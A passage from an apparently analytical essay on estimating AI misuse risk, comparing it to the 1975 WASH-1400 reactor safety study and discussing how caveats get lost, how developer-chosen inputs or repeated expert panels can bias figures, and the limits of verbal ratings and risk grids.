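Nuclear regulators had this dispute half a century ago. In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission began a study of reactor accidents to help Congress decide the future of the Price-Anderson Act, which limits the industry's liability. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the regulatory work, published the study in October 1975 as WASH-1400. The researchers combined event trees, the method that the Department of Homeland Security later applied to bioterrorism, with fault trees, which trace a safety system's failure back to its possible causes. They multiplied probabilities along the branches, much as SaferAI does with the steps of a cyberattack.

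The press release presented the results with great confidence. It put the yearly chance that someone living near a plant would die in a reactor accident at one in five billion. It also claimed that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. The NRC's chairman called the report "a soundly based and impressive work".

Members of Congress had misgivings, especially about the executive summary, and in 1977 the NRC asked seven outside specialists to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not decide whether the calculated probability of a core melt was too high or too low. They were certain the study had understated its error bands, but could not tell by how much. Their reasons included thin data, poor statistics and inconsistent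 handling of uncertainty between stages of the calculation.

Some of the errors the reviewers found made reactors look more dangerous than they were. The study did not account for operators' ability to improvise during an accident, and regulators' habit of caution influenced the values chosen for uncertain quantities. Other errors made reactors look safer. The study did not deal adequately with single causes that disable several safety systems at once, and the reviewers did not believe its conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. Nobody could correct the total, because the errors ran in both directions and there was no way to weigh them against each other.

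Lewis and colleagues nevertheless considered the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more widely wherever data or expertise allowed. Where the data were too thin, they recommended using the trees to learn how accidents could unfold, and stating the limits of knowledge "without pressure to quantify". One member, Frank von Hippel, dissented in part. He doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that a core melt was much less likely than operating experience alone could show, the same limit that 3/*n* describes.

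The NRC accepted the findings in January 1979. In the policy statement that its chairman sent to Congress, Hendrie (1979), the commission withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall accident risk as reliable. It still supported wider use of the method. It allowed staff to use the probabilities to compare designs or types of accident if they took the criticisms into account, but not as the main basis for any regulatory decision.

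Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after equipment failures and human errors. WASH-1400's ranking of dangers had been useful even though its estimate of total risk was not useful at the time. The study had identified small coolant leaks, operating disturbances and human error as important sources of risk, and the 1978 reviewers had complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this.

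The accident increased interest in probabilities. The NRC's *Nuclear Power Plant Accident Considerations Under the National Environmental Policy Act* revised how environmental reviews treat very unlikely severe accidents, and the NRC later set safety goals to keep the radiological risk to the public at an acceptable level. According to Touzet and colleagues, modern analyses estimate in turn how often a core will be damaged, how often radioactive material will escape, and how it will affect people nearby. Regulators also still require plants to withstand a fixed list of severe accidents.

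### Reactors and attackers

SaferAI's researchers cite this history to argue for patience with their first attempt. The comparison holds for some parts of misuse but not others.

Pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to count the failures, and engineers can test more of them. A few steps of an attack can be measured in a similar way, because red teams can repeatedly test a filter or a simulated company network. But there is no similar way to measure the number of attackers, who also adapt to defences.

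Reactors also stay in service for decades, so analysts can correct a risk estimate while it still matters. AI companies replace models within months, and criminals change their methods. Murray and colleagues cite the Cl0p ransomware group, which used to lock files and steal data but now increasingly just steals data. They expect modellers will have to keep updating their risk models and eventually retire them.

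Reactor risk estimates also benefited from outside pressure. Congress questioned the study, and the reviewers spent a year on it with the regulator's cooperation. They still had trouble following the calculations, which they considered a serious fault because it made the study harder for others to review. Misuse modellers can avoid this fault by publishing their work, but developers have mostly not done so.

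Misuse estimates seem most likely to improve for ordinary cybercrime, because attacks are frequent and some of the steps can be tested. Estimates of pandemic risk can improve for the laboratory steps, but hardly at all for the number of people who would try to cause a pandemic.

### How a figure gains authority

A weak figure can come to look strong in several ways. The most familiar is the loss of caveats, and the reactor study provides evidence of it. Lewis and colleagues found that the executive summary, by far the part most widely read by the public and policymakers, did not sufficiently emphasise the uncertainties or give the full consequences of an accident. Lewis told the NRC that it was not really a summary, and that somebody had written it as a public statement that reactors were safe. To keep the caveats attached, the NRC decided to send out the study only together with the critical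 review and its own policy statement.

Criticism can leave out detail too. In January 1979 the television news programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report said in *Nuclear Reactors* that the NRC had withdrawn its endorsement of the 1975 report. The commission had withdrawn its endorsement of the summary and rejected the overall figure, but it still backed the method. According to an official record from the same year, the NRC told a correspondent that it had accepted the review without withdrawing its support for the study.

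No developer's misuse figure has such a history yet, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a full one. Similar losses occur in the AI field, though. Narayanan and Kapoor describe experts' vague fears turning into precise-looking percentages, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, presented her 15% estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe as a sign of optimism. Narayanan and Kapoor thought an optimist's number would be about a thousand times smaller.

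Authority can also come from whoever does the calculating. A regulator usually sets a reactor's limits, whereas an AI developer may choose the inputs, the formula and the threshold. The reactor study shows that an organisation's habits can influence uncertain inputs without anyone cheating, although in that case they made the inputs more cautious. Collman and colleagues infer from commercial incentives that AI companies are pulled away from caution, but they have no documented case of a company shading an input. Outsiders would struggle to find one while the inputs are unpublished.

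In the worked example, the experts would need to shade their estimates very little. If they lowered all four best guesses by 35% and kept the relative widths of their ranges, the mean would fall from $11 million to just under the limit. They would then expect 6.5 attempts a year instead of 10, and $65 million of damage per success instead of $100 million. Each range extends at least a factor of 5 either way, so no reviewer could call the new values unreasonable.

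A pass mark can have the same effect even if everybody is honest, because people look harder for mistakes in a result they did not want. Suppose a model is too dangerous, but a fresh panel of experts would still estimate its risk as below the limit 30% of the time. A developer that accepts the first pass and asks a new panel after each fail has about a 66% chance of obtaining a properly elicited passing estimate within three attempts.

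People tend to give numbers too much weight, which makes all of this worse. Touzet and colleagues, who favour quantifying risk, warn that this happens especially when the numbers look precise. They also cite the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who criticises safety cases because authors who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that it is. She would have them try to show that it is unsafe.

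### Ratings in words

A developer can avoid these problems by rating the risk "low" or "moderate", as most company frameworks do in some form. Such ratings are harder to mistake for measurements, and experts don't have to make up a figure for the number of attackers when they have no idea what it is.

But verbal claims lose their caveats too. Collman and colleagues show this by adding the missing hedges to sentences from company frameworks. Anthropic wrote that a set of protections "is appropriate for all of our current models", and they insert "we believe" before that claim. Google DeepMind wrote about models that "pose risks of severe harm", and they would add "we assess to" before "pose".

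Verbal ratings also hide the size of a risk. Two experts who agree that a risk is low may have in mind expected harms of $100,000 and $10 million a year, and they will not discover their disagreement until someone asks for a number. Clymer and colleagues' safety case requires a numerical threshold, so it first converts a framework's qualitative risk levels into quantities. A developer that rates a risk as low and releases the model also makes this conversion, even if implicitly, because it treats the expected harm as acceptable.

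Many organisations compromise by using a grid with bands of likelihood on one axis and bands of harm on the other. The UK government's National Risk Register does this. Touzet and colleagues report that Wisakanto and colleagues have proposed a similar scheme for AI, arguing that coarse bands suit new and rare dangers better than precise probabilities.

Bands can also distort comparisons between risks. If each likelihood and harm band covers a factor of 10, two risks in the same cell of the grid can differ by up to a hundredfold in expected harm. A grid can even rank the risk with the lower expected harm higher. For example, a 0.9% chance of losing $90 million is an expected loss of $810,000, while a 1.1% chance of losing $12 million is an expected loss of $132,000. If the likelihood bands are 0.1% to 1% and 1% to 10%, and both losses fall in the harm band from $10 million to $100 million,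 the second risk gets the higher rating.

A developer could instead attach a range to the word and call the added risk "low, between $100,000 and $10 million a year". Even though this range spans a factor of 100, the true value would fall outside it about three times in ten, judging by the experts' own ranges in the worked example. The $2 million limit falls within the range, so the developer could not decide from the rating alone whether to release the model.
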